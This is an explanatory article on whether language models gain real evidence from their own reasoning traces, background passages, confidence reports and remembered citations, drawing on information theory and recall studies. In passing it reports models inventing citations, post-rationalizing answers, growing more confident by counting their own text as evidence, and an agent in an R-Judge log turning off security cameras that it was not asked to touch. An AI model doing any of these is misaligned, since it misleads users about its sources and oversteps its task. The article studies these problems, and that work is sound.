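# Do language models gather evidence when they write their own grounding, or only appear to?

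## What is a self-generated grounding signal?

A self-generated grounding signal is any text or score that a language model produces and then uses, or presents, as support for its answer. Grounding means making an answer depend on evidence that bears on whether the answer is true. For example, a chatbot answering a history question may first write a paragraph of background, then add that it is "90% sure" and name a book. Each of these would count as some evidence if it came from a librarian, but it is much less clear whether they count as evidence when the model that wrote the answer also wrote them.

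### Where a model's answers come from

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its continuations resemble the training data. In the process, the weights come to store a great deal of factual information, which Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls parametric knowledge. A model can produce this information without being given a document, but the information is incomplete, goes out of date, and is hard to correct without expensive retraining.

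The context is the text a model can read while it answers. The survey *Beyond the Parameters* (2026) defines it as the visible sequence of tokens during generation. It includes the user's question and any document the user pastes in. It also includes everything the model has already written in its reply, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A sentence the model just wrote and a sentence from an encyclopedia both enter the computation of the next token as part of the context.

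The usual distinction between contextual and parametric knowledge is awkward to apply to self-generated grounding, where a text's origin matters more than its presence in the context. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) follows earlier work in classifying output as contextual knowledge if the input context entails it, and as parametric knowledge otherwise. This rule works well when a person has supplied the context. But if a model writes a background passage, reads it back and copies its answer from it, the rule would class the answer as contextual, even though the whole passage came from the model's weights.

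Retrieval means fetching text from a source outside the model, such as a search engine or a database, and placing it in the context. This often helps. *KScope* (2025) reports that supporting documents raised the share of questions that models consistently answered correctly, across nine models and four datasets, though in some cases the documents led the models to guess. In closed-book question answering, the model answers factual questions without outside documents. Researchers use it to measure parametric knowledge, often with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, or Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

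Many models now write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. This is known as chain of thought. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, describe it as two steps. The model generates a trace from the question, then generates an answer from the question and the trace. In their example, the question is what the capital of Australia is. Listing the major cities, and then considering the idea of a purpose-built capital, may help the model recall "Canberra".

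Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for answers that can be checked. In the basic form that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model generates several candidate solutions, a checking program gives each a 1 or a 0, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Ma and Hewitt adapted this to trivia. An exact match earned 1, a reply that merely contained the right answer earned 0.5, and a badly formatted reply lost 0.1. The reward depended only on the final answer, not on whether the statements in the trace were true. They remark that the right reasoning for recall is whatever elicits the memory, and that it need not be deductive or even readable by people.

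### Six kinds of signal

Self-generated signals come in at least six forms.

- Recalled facts in a reasoning trace. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning switched off it gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it first listed the kings and then answered correctly.
- A background passage. Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate rather than Retrieve*, prompted InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to "Generate a background document to answer the given question", then gave it the passage to read and asked the question again.
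- Simulated search results. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, used a template in which the model writes a search query between one pair of tags and the "information" found between another pair. No search engine takes part. The model composes the query and the results in one continuous run.
- A confidence report or self-check. A quiz for lay readers in *PatchLens* (2026) includes the sentence "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin." The model generates the percentage the same way it generates the city.
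- A citation from memory. Asked for a source on the history of the tea trade, a model with no search tool writes an author, a title and a year. The book may or may not exist.
- A risk analysis, a written account of what could go wrong with a request or an action. Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*, showed models logs of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and asked for an analysis, then for a label of "safe" or "unsafe" with the analysis in view. In one log, a user leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent turns off the security cameras too.

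A trace, a background passage or a risk analysis usually comes before the answer, so it can change the answer. A citation or a percentage added after the answer cannot have influenced it, unless the system lets the model go back and revise.

### The library example

Suppose a user asks what year a small town's public library opened. The model replies "1911" and adds a passage that it presents as remembered from a local history: the library opened in 1911 in a brick building on Mill Street, paid for by a grain merchant. It then cites page 88 of *Libraries of the Upper Valley* (1968). The town, passage and book are invented for this example, but replies of this kind are common, and three quite different things could produce one.

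One possibility is that information came from outside the model. The system behind the chatbot fetched a page from the town council's website, and the passage repeats what the page contains. The year can then be right even if the training data never mentioned the town, and if the council's page gave 1913, the answer should be 1913. The passage is then no longer purely the model's own work. The outside source need not be the internet; it can be another model. Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, where they inserted explanations into the context of test questions: an explanation by the tested model adds "only information the model already has", while one by a larger teacher model can supply knowledge the tested model lacks. The next section covers the formal version of that limit.

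Alternatively, the date was in the weights, but the bare question failed to bring it out. The model would have answered "1921" if asked directly, but it arrives at 1911 after writing about Mill Street and the grain merchant. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts it stored but cannot recall (lost keys). The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and sampled eight responses per task. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it more than half the time when given the original passage up to that point. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, in different wordings and from both directions. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without a reasoning trace they could not recall 25–33% of them.

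The strongest models stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, with a gap of only a few percentage points, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. So a model seems likely to have stored facts about a small-town library but to have trouble recalling them. These results may not apply to the library, though, because every fact in the test came from Wikipedia, and a model may well have stored nothing about a library that no widely copied page mentions.

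The remaining possibility is that the passage and the citation changed only how well supported the answer looks. The model might have written "1911" even without the passage. Or it might have had no date stored, guessed 1911 because that was plausible for a brick library, and based the rest of the reply on the guess. Settling on an answer first and then attaching a source or reason that fits it is called post-rationalization.

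Citations can raise readers' trust in an answer even when the answer was written without them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. ChatGPT wrote each answer before a web search found pages to match it, so the citations could not have affected the answers. For some participants, the researchers replaced these citations with random ones taken from other people's questions. Random citations still raised trust, though less than relevant ones, and five citations raised it no more than one. Participants checked the links on only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.77%), where "checking" meant hovering the mouse over the citation number to see the address. When people checked random citations, they trusted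 the answer about as much as one with no citations, but this sample is small.

*Search Arena* (2025) analyzed votes on a public platform for comparing search-equipped chatbots. It also found that irrelevant citations predicted a user's preference almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim (estimated coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29).

Experts seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform on which researchers compare answers about scientific literature, found that they clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons. The experts, who had access to the sources, slightly preferred answers that drew on more varied sources and slightly disliked answers with more citations overall. In a much smaller dataset, expert judges also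 penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. The same paper tested four open-weight models as judges, without access to the sources. All four favoured varied citations more strongly than the experts did, with an effect of 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points per standard deviation, compared with 1.8 for the experts. Developers use judgements of this kind to train models, so judges that respond to how a reference list looks could teach models to imitate its appearance.

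A signal can help the model recall a fact and still mislead the reader. The Mill Street passage may be what led the model to the correct year, 1911, while the user mistakes it for a quotation from a local history that may not exist. Evidence that a kind of signal improves answers therefore does not show whether readers should treat it as a source, and a fabricated citation does not prove that the year beside it is wrong.

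### Why accuracy cannot tell the cases apart

Looking up the date doesn't show where the model got it. If the library did open in 1911, the reply is correct whether the year came from the council's page, from a memory that the passage prompted, or from a lucky guess. One of the correct options in the *PatchLens* quiz fits the last two cases, saying that the model's output "matched a true fact but nothing was looked up". A wrong answer is no more informative because, as Calderon and colleagues point out, accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it stored but can't recall.

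An accuracy gain averaged over many questions doesn't by itself show why writing a passage helps. Suppose a model answers a thousand questions about small-town libraries more accurately when it writes a passage first. The content of the passages may have helped, or the extra text may only have given the model more computation before it answered. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning traces of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off.

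An insertion can also raise accuracy by changing the model's answers without steering them toward the truth. Accuracy changes by the share of answers that flip from wrong to right, minus the share that flip from right to wrong. A model that is usually wrong has many more wrong answers to change than right ones, so even random changes can raise its accuracy. In 2026 experiments by Yu and colleagues, inserting blank space into medical exam questions raised the accuracy of the smallest model, OLMo-2 1B, from 21.2% to 24.7%. The blanks corrected the answer in 18.8% of trials and broke it in 15.3%, and the gain failed a statistical test for consistent movement toward the truth. Yu and colleagues call this an undirected perturbation. An insertion can also change many answers while barely affecting accuracy. On another test, explanations from the teacher model changed the answer of a 7-billion-parameter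 OLMo model in 19.1% of trials but moved its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Telling the cases apart requires comparisons that change one thing at a time. Researchers can remove the Mill Street passage and repeat the question several times. If the model keeps answering 1911, it did not need the passage. They can also replace the passage with meaningless text of similar length, called a filler control, and check whether the model still gives the same year. When there is a real document, they can change the date in it and check whether the answer changes to match.

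## Can a model's own text contain information the model lacked?

A model's own text cannot contain information the model lacked if the text depends only on the question, the model's weights and chance. This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, which says that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. But the theorem describes a reader with unlimited computation. A real model cannot use everything in its weights at once, so its own text can still help it answer the question.

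### The data processing inequality

Suppose again that a user asks when a small town's library opened. The argument needs five symbols:

- Y is the true answer, the year the library really opened.
- Q is the question.
- W is the model's weights.
- G is the text the model generates before it answers.
- R is a document retrieved from outside the model.

The library opened in one particular year, so it may seem odd to give Y a probability. The probabilities describe how often each answer would be right across many questions that look the same to someone holding the same data. Entropy, written H, measures the remaining uncertainty in bits; two equally likely years make one bit. Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which a piece of data lowers the entropy:

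I(Y; G | Q, W) = H(Y | Q, W) − H(Y | Q, W, G)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula measures how much a reader who already has the question and the full weights would learn from the generated text.

A model chooses each token using the question, the weights, the tokens so far and a random draw. If S stands for all the random draws, then the whole text is a function of three things: G = g(Q, W, S). The draws have nothing to do with when the library opened. For a given Q and W, any particular passage is therefore just as likely if the true year is 1911 as if it is 1913:

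P(G | Y, Q, W) = P(G | Q, W)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new data, then gives:

P(Y | G, Q, W) = P(Y | Q, W) × P(G | Y, Q, W) / P(G | Q, W) = P(Y | Q, W)

The passage doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the two entropies are equal and I(Y; G | Q, W) = 0. Writing more doesn't change this, because every extra token comes from the same three inputs.

The more familiar form of the inequality is I(Y; G) ≤ I(Y; Q, W), which means that the passage holds no more information about the year than the question and the weights hold together. It may still hold a lot, and a person without the weights can learn the year from the passage if the weights contained it.

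Unlike the model's own text, a retrieved document can depend on Y by a route that bypasses the weights. The town council took the date on its page from its own records. Suppose the weights leave 1911 and 1913 equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that pages like this one name the right year nine times out of ten. An ideal reader of the page has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so I(Y; R | Q, W) is 0.53 bits. It could be zero if the page were about another library or the weights already settled the year.

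*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves a related bound, that a model's output has no more mutual information with the truth than its input has. This bound is very loose for factual questions. If someone asks when a particular library opened, there is only one right answer, so in principle the question determines the answer and the bound allows 100% accuracy. If we instead treat the facts as uncertain and condition on the model's weights, the limit depends on what that particular model has stored.

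Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used the inequality to compare one model reasoning alone with several model instances passing messages. The messages are a function of the single model's context. Anyone with that context could generate the messages and apply the same decision rule to them, so the lowest error rate achievable from the context is no higher than the lowest achievable from the messages.

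Tran and Kiela gave each system the same budget of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require chaining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single model answered 39.0% correctly, two debaters 38.0%, and a chain of workers 37.6%, averaged over four models and two test sets. The single model did worse than the debaters at 100 tokens, a budget too small for useful reasoning. It also did worse on one test with Gemini 2.5 Pro (60% against 66%), although Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget setting didn't reliably control how much the model reasoned.

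### Why the text can still help

The inequality compares the messages with everything in the context, but a model may not be able to use all of it, because relevant facts can get lost in a long or noisy input. Tran and Kiela point out that the inequality doesn't rank the messages against this degraded context, so a well-organised set of messages may beat a single pass through a confusing input. *PACE* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, likewise limits the result to cases where the token budget is fixed and the single model's reasoning doesn't get worse as its context grows.

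Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure of information that takes the reader's limits into account. They start with a set V of the predictors that the reader is able to use. For each predictor f, they take the average of −log f[x](y), its "surprise" at the true answer y after seeing the input x. The smallest average that any predictor in V achieves is the V-entropy, H_V(Y | X). Usable information is the improvement that the input makes possible:

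I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

If V, the set of predictors available to a reader, contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the text can increase usable information. Their example is an encrypted message whose public key is known. With unlimited computation, a reader could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same information in the ordinary sense. For a reader who can only process ordinary language, the encrypted version contains almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some.

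The same thing can happen with stored facts. Suppose a model's weights record whether a town's mayor was born there and whether its librarian was, and each is as likely as not. The model must say whether the answer is the same for both. It can look up only one stored fact per step, but it can use anything it has already written. If it must answer in one step, the fact it looks up leaves the answer at 50–50, so the usable information is zero. If it first writes down the fact about the mayor, it can look up the fact about the librarian in the next step and compare the two, which raises the usable information to one bit. An ideal reader would gain nothing from the sentence about the mayor because it would already have both facts.

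*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure, which captures what one variable adds for a limited reader beyond another variable. This is the relevant quantity for self-generated text, and it can be positive even though I(Y; G | Q, W) is zero. The recall experiments in the next section in effect test when it is positive.

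*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the chess program AlphaZero as an example of how much computation can add. AlphaZero learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the training procedure are short, so by the ordinary measures training added almost no information, yet nobody with limited computing power could have seen the strategies just by reading the rules.

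Computation can also produce output that a limited observer can't learn from. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of black and white cells after 48 steps of a fixed rule. Under one rule, the models learned the pattern almost at once because there was little to learn. Under another, they made no progress because the output was effectively random to them. Under a third, they kept improving with more computation. These experiments concern what a model learns in training, not what it gains by reading its own text, but they are a reason not to assume that more processing produces more usable content.

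Chess is also a favourable case because the rules determine which moves are good, whereas the library's opening year depends only on what happened in the town. Xu and colleagues prove that if an input is statistically independent of the answer, its usable information is zero for every set of predictors. So if the question and the weights contain no information about the year, neither does any passage generated from them. In practice the weights usually contain something relevant, such as when towns of that size tended to build brick libraries. Writing may turn this into a better guess, but it can't supply the town's own record.

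Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make a similar distinction. They treat the data processing inequality as an upper limit on information, and argue that different procedures can extract different parts of the information within that limit.

Usable information can't be negative, because the definition takes the best predictor in V and requires V to include the option of ignoring the input. A real model has no such guarantee, so if it writes a false passage and then copies from it, it may do worse than if it had written nothing.

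### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative, B, 0.4. The odds on A are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The model writes a passage asserting A, then treats the passage as an independent source that is right 80% of the time. Such a source would assert A four times as often when A is true as when it is false (0.8/0.2), so the odds become 1.5 × 4 = 6, a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86.

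The factor should be 1, not 4. The same weights produced both the passage and the 0.6, and given those weights, the passage was equally likely whichever answer is true. The probability should therefore stay at 0.6.

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 on each of 1,000 questions, and A is true for 600 of them. If the model writes a passage for A 60% of the time, whether or not A is true, it will do so for 360 of the 600 questions where A is true and 240 of the 400 where it is false. A is therefore true for 360 of the 600 passages that support it, or 60%, the same as before the model wrote them. An independent witness who is right 80% of the time would assert A for 480 of the 600 questions where it is true and 80 of the 400 where it is false, so A would be true in 480 of the 560 cases where the witness asserted it, or 86%.

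A model's passages might be right 80% of the time over a whole test because the test includes many easy questions, but that average doesn't apply to questions on which the model is close to undecided. The error also grows with each passage. A second passage for A, counted the same way, would raise the probability to 96%, and a third to 99%.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call a closely related error self-delusion. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. The model must then choose without knowing where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice the way it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in that box, though the true probability is still one half.

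Language models learn from text by people who often had some reason for what they wrote. When a local historian wrote that the library opened in 1911, the sentence was some evidence for that date, but a model that generates the same sentence may continue as though it had read the historian's. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own outputs as interventions, meaning things it did, and updating only on what comes back from outside. They also show that training can teach a model to make this distinction. The problem shrinks when the input already identifies the right answer, because there is then no uncertainty about the answer for the model's output to distort.

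Double counting should be statistically detectable. The probability someone holds before seeing new evidence should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, because if they expected the evidence to raise or lower it, they should have adjusted it already. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It holds for the independent witness, where the probability of A rises to 0.86 in 56% of cases and falls to 0.27 in the other 44%, which averages to the starting value of 0.60. With self-written passages, the probability rises to 0.86 in 60% of cases and falls to 0.27 in 40%, which averages 0.62, so the model drifts toward the answer it already favoured.

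*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of drift in six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The tasks were forecasting events, discussing contested opinions and deciding whether to accept scientific papers. A separate judge model rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each step of the reasoning supported a position. The researchers tested whether the starting rating predicted the direction of later changes. In 51 of 54 chain-of-thought setups, the ratings tended to move further in the initial direction. All three exceptions were in paper review and, oddly, used a prompt that told the model to favour its initial view.

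The drift was small in forecasting, with an average slope of 0.037 per reasoning step, and larger for contested opinions (0.103). Random error in the judge's ratings would push the slope below zero, so it doesn't explain the positive slopes. Double counting is only one possible cause. The drift could also come from a model that starts out too cautious and correctly moves further in its initial direction as it reasons. That should improve its accuracy, but He and colleagues found that forecasting setups with stronger drift made worse predictions. They did not find this link in paper review, and did not systematically study how training a model to reason affects the drift.

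### Where outside information gets in

The derivation no longer holds once the generated text depends on something besides the question, the weights and chance. If the model consults a tool, and T is the query and result together, the text can carry information about the answer that the weights lacked, but no more than T does: I(Y; G | Q, W) ≤ I(Y; T | Q, W). A model that summarises the council's page has one source for the date, and counting the page and the summary separately would repeat the error above.

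Some tools only save computation. A calculator's output is a function of the numbers typed in, so an ideal reader would learn nothing from it, although a model that is bad at long division would. A program that opens a file or reads a sensor can bring in facts that no amount of computation would have produced. *PACE* lists external tools and running code in a sandbox among the ways that multi-agent systems can get around the limit Tran and Kiela describe. These methods could help by saving computation or by bringing in new facts.

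A model with different weights can supply facts that the first model lacks, but a second copy of the same model can't. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified debate in which each agent updates its belief by counting its neighbours' answers. If the neighbours' average belief in the correct answer equals the agent's own, another round of debate leaves the agent's expected belief unchanged.

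*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this theorem with one by Hu and colleagues (2025) that appears to contradict it. Hu's theorem states that if one response in the pool strongly fits the truth, the next round should be more accurate. The two theorems rest on different assumptions. One copy of a model may happen to write down a stored fact that the others failed to recall, which increases the information the others can use. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) finds that in the simplified debate, more varied agents improve the starting odds but don't change how debate affects those odds. Debate itself helps on average only if the agents give more weight to answers whose stated confidence tracks correctness.

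A user's correction is also outside information, though the user may be wrong. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos instead, and the chatbot agrees, but when asked again it goes back to cheeseburgers. The customer's message was the only evidence in the conversation, so the chatbot should have given its own earlier claim no weight.

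Information can also enter through selection. Suppose a model writes twenty passages about the library and an archivist keeps the one that matches the town's records. Although the model wrote every word, the chosen passage depends on the records, because the archivist would have kept a different one if the records had given a different year. Zenil and colleagues stress that this works only if the check is independent. When the same family of models writes and judges the candidates, a rising score may reflect closer agreement among the models rather than greater accuracy.

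For the same reason, a document from outside the model isn't always new evidence. If a council employee had used the same model to write the history page from memory, retrieving the page would return a date that came from W.

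## How does writing down facts help a model recall an answer?

Writing down related facts seems to help in two ways. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, and the facts make the right answer easier to recall. Both seem to work mainly for facts that the weights already store. The most detailed evidence comes from one 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers were more often wrong when it had first written down something false.

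### Knowledge that a direct question misses

Writing can help recall only if the model stores answers that a direct question fails to bring out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. To measure it, they pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one. A scoring method's K is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. External methods can use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while internal methods can also use the intermediate values it computes to get them. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method reaches a clearly higher K than every external one.

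One of their questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The internal method was a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained on other questions to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
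|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The generation probabilities rank the correct answer higher in three of these pairs (K = 3/8), and the probe ranks it higher in all eight (K = 1).

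Across about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K averaged 40% higher than that of the best external method. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. This is closer to recognition than to recall, because the researchers had to supply the correct answer before the probe could rank it.

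A small hint is often enough for a model to produce the correct answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers of two or more tokens, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy in every model. The correct token is outside information that narrows the possible answers, so some of these corrections may be good guesses. But the models also solved most of the same errors through their own sampled reasoning, which suggests that they had stored many of these answers.

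The form of the request can matter just as much. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports facts that a model had learned from declarative sentences but never produced when the request was written as a list. Rewriting the request to end in "is" raised accuracy from 0% to 94.8%. Keeping the original wording but replacing one internal state with the one the declarative form produces raised it to 96.3%. A model's own text also changes its internal state, so it could plausibly enable or prevent recall of a fact in the same way.

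### Reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, three models whose reasoning users can switch on or off. Each model's weights are the same in both modes, so a difference between the modes can't come from what the model has stored.

The test used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, and each model answered every question 100 times in each mode. The EntityQuestions questions follow simple templates, such as who wrote a given book or whom a given person married. These questions are easy to understand, so the difficulty lies almost entirely in recalling the answer.

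The measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n samples are correct, the standard estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 5 of 100 samples are correct, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 42% and pass@100 is 100%.

Pass@k was higher with reasoning for all three models on both sets, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, the model without reasoning would catch up as k grew, because it would produce the same answers given enough attempts.

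More varied guessing could also raise pass@k, since a model that names a different year each time will eventually name the right one. Calderon and colleagues checked for this in their own study of Wikipedia facts and found that models trained to reason gave correct answers more consistently with reasoning on. More varied guessing would have made their correct answers less consistent.

The gain also does not seem to come from splitting hard questions into steps. In SimpleQA-Verified, 903 of the 1,000 questions need only one fact. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on the complex questions, although there were too few of these to rule out a difference.

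### Extra tokens as extra computation

A model performs a fixed sequence of operations for each token it generates, so a longer trace gives it more computation before the answer, even if the trace is meaningless. Gekhman and colleagues call this the computational buffer effect. They tested it with the filler control described earlier, which repeats "Let me think." The filler raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 5.6 points on SimpleQA-Verified and by 9.7 points on EntityQuestions, from 45.7% to 55.4%.

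These gains might have come from the reasoning mode itself, for instance if Google had trained the model more heavily in that mode. To check, the researchers left reasoning on and replaced the trace with a single "Let me think." This helped less than repeating the phrase. Both traces used the same mode and neither contained useful information, so the difference must come from length.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler increased up to about 2,048 tokens and then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No amount of filler matched real reasoning across the full range of k.

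In single-answer accuracy, however, filler came close to ordinary reasoning. In a later test on slightly fewer questions, ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. By a rough comparison with those scores, since the question sets differ slightly, filler produced about three quarters of the gain from reasoning on the first set and more than four fifths on the second. The evidence that the content of the trace matters therefore comes mainly from the pass@k curves, which include answers the model gives only rarely, and much less from single-answer accuracy.

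In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, it wrongly answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. Repeated filler also led to 2018, while a single "Let me think." led to a wrong answer. The example illustrates the effect but is weak evidence for it, because a model choosing between two neighbouring years will often be right by luck.

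Gekhman and colleagues note that early studies found no benefit from filler tokens. Those studies predate today's reasoning models, which may learn during training to use the extra tokens.

### Facts as cues

Real traces did better than filler, so their content must help. For simple questions, the traces mostly listed candidate answers, recalled related facts or described a search plan, and rarely contained step-by-step deductions. Gekhman and colleagues proposed that the related facts make the right answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming. The name comes from priming in psychology, where thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to recall.

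To test this, they had to separate the facts from the rest of the trace:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted a list of self-contained facts from each trace, leaving out plans and loose keywords.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed facts that only repeated the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed any statement that linked the correct answer to the question. It then did the same for the answer the model had actually given, which was sometimes different.

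Without the third step, the test would be trivial, because the model could copy the answer from the list.

The researchers then used each list in two ways. They gave it to the model as additional context with reasoning switched off, and they put it in place of the trace with reasoning left on. Each condition had its own control with filler of similar length. In the first control, the filler was the sentence "There is no factual information in the context." repeated as needed.

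Both conditions with facts clearly beat their controls. The facts helped even with reasoning off, and they helped more when they replaced the reasoning trace. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list of facts did as well as full reasoning and used far fewer tokens.

The question about the tenth king of Nepal illustrates the procedure. Gemini 2.5 Flash got it right only with reasoning on. The trace listed all ten kings, including the correct answer, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The filter removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and left the first nine kings. Given those nine with reasoning off, the model again answered Birendra. Given filler of the same length, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

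The model produced the list of nine kings from its own weights, but the list may still make the question easier. Few texts in the training data are likely to mention "the tenth king of Nepal", while many list the kings in order or record who succeeded whom. With nine names in the context, the model only has to continue a familiar sequence. This explanation is plausible for one case, but the experiment doesn't show how the facts affect the model's internal computation.

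Some of the lists may still have revealed the answer, because the filter removed only statements that tied it to the question. A list could still mention Birendra in another context. The researchers repeated the reasoning-off test with a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer. The facts helped less, but still considerably more than filler. Even these lists come from traces in which the model may already have found the answer, so the remaining facts could point to it indirectly.

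### When the recalled facts are false

A model that writes its own cues can write false ones. To see how often false facts accompanied a wrong answer, Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with web search, to judge each fact separately in all 100 traces for each question. They excluded traces that contained no facts or contained facts Gemini couldn't judge. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false.

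On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

The checker was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so it probably mislabeled some true but obscure facts as incorrect. The researchers checked only 20 labels by hand and agreed with all of them.

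A bigger problem is that some questions are harder than others. A model that knows little about an obscure musician tends to write false facts about her and also get her record label wrong, even if the false facts have no effect on the answer. The researchers therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They kept only questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and dropped those that the model always or never answered correctly.

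Each remaining question was a point on a graph, with the share of correct answers after clean traces on the horizontal axis and the share after hallucinated traces on the vertical axis. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. For a line through zero, a slope of 0.84 means that a model that answers a question correctly after 50% of clean traces answers it correctly after 42% of hallucinated ones.

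This difference is much smaller than the one in the overall figures, especially on EntityQuestions, so question difficulty probably explains much of the original gap. Even the smaller difference may be an overestimate, because the share for clean traces can be calculated from as few as ten traces, and random error in the horizontal position tends to flatten a fitted line.

The comparison controls for everything that stays the same across attempts at one question, including its topic, its wording and how much the model has stored about it, but not for what varies between attempts. An early random choice might lead the model to the wrong person, which would produce both false facts and a wrong answer. Or the model might settle on a wrong answer first and then write false facts that fit it, which is post-rationalization. The result is therefore still a correlation. One causal test would be to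 replace a true fact with a false one, leave the rest of the trace unchanged and check whether the answer changes.

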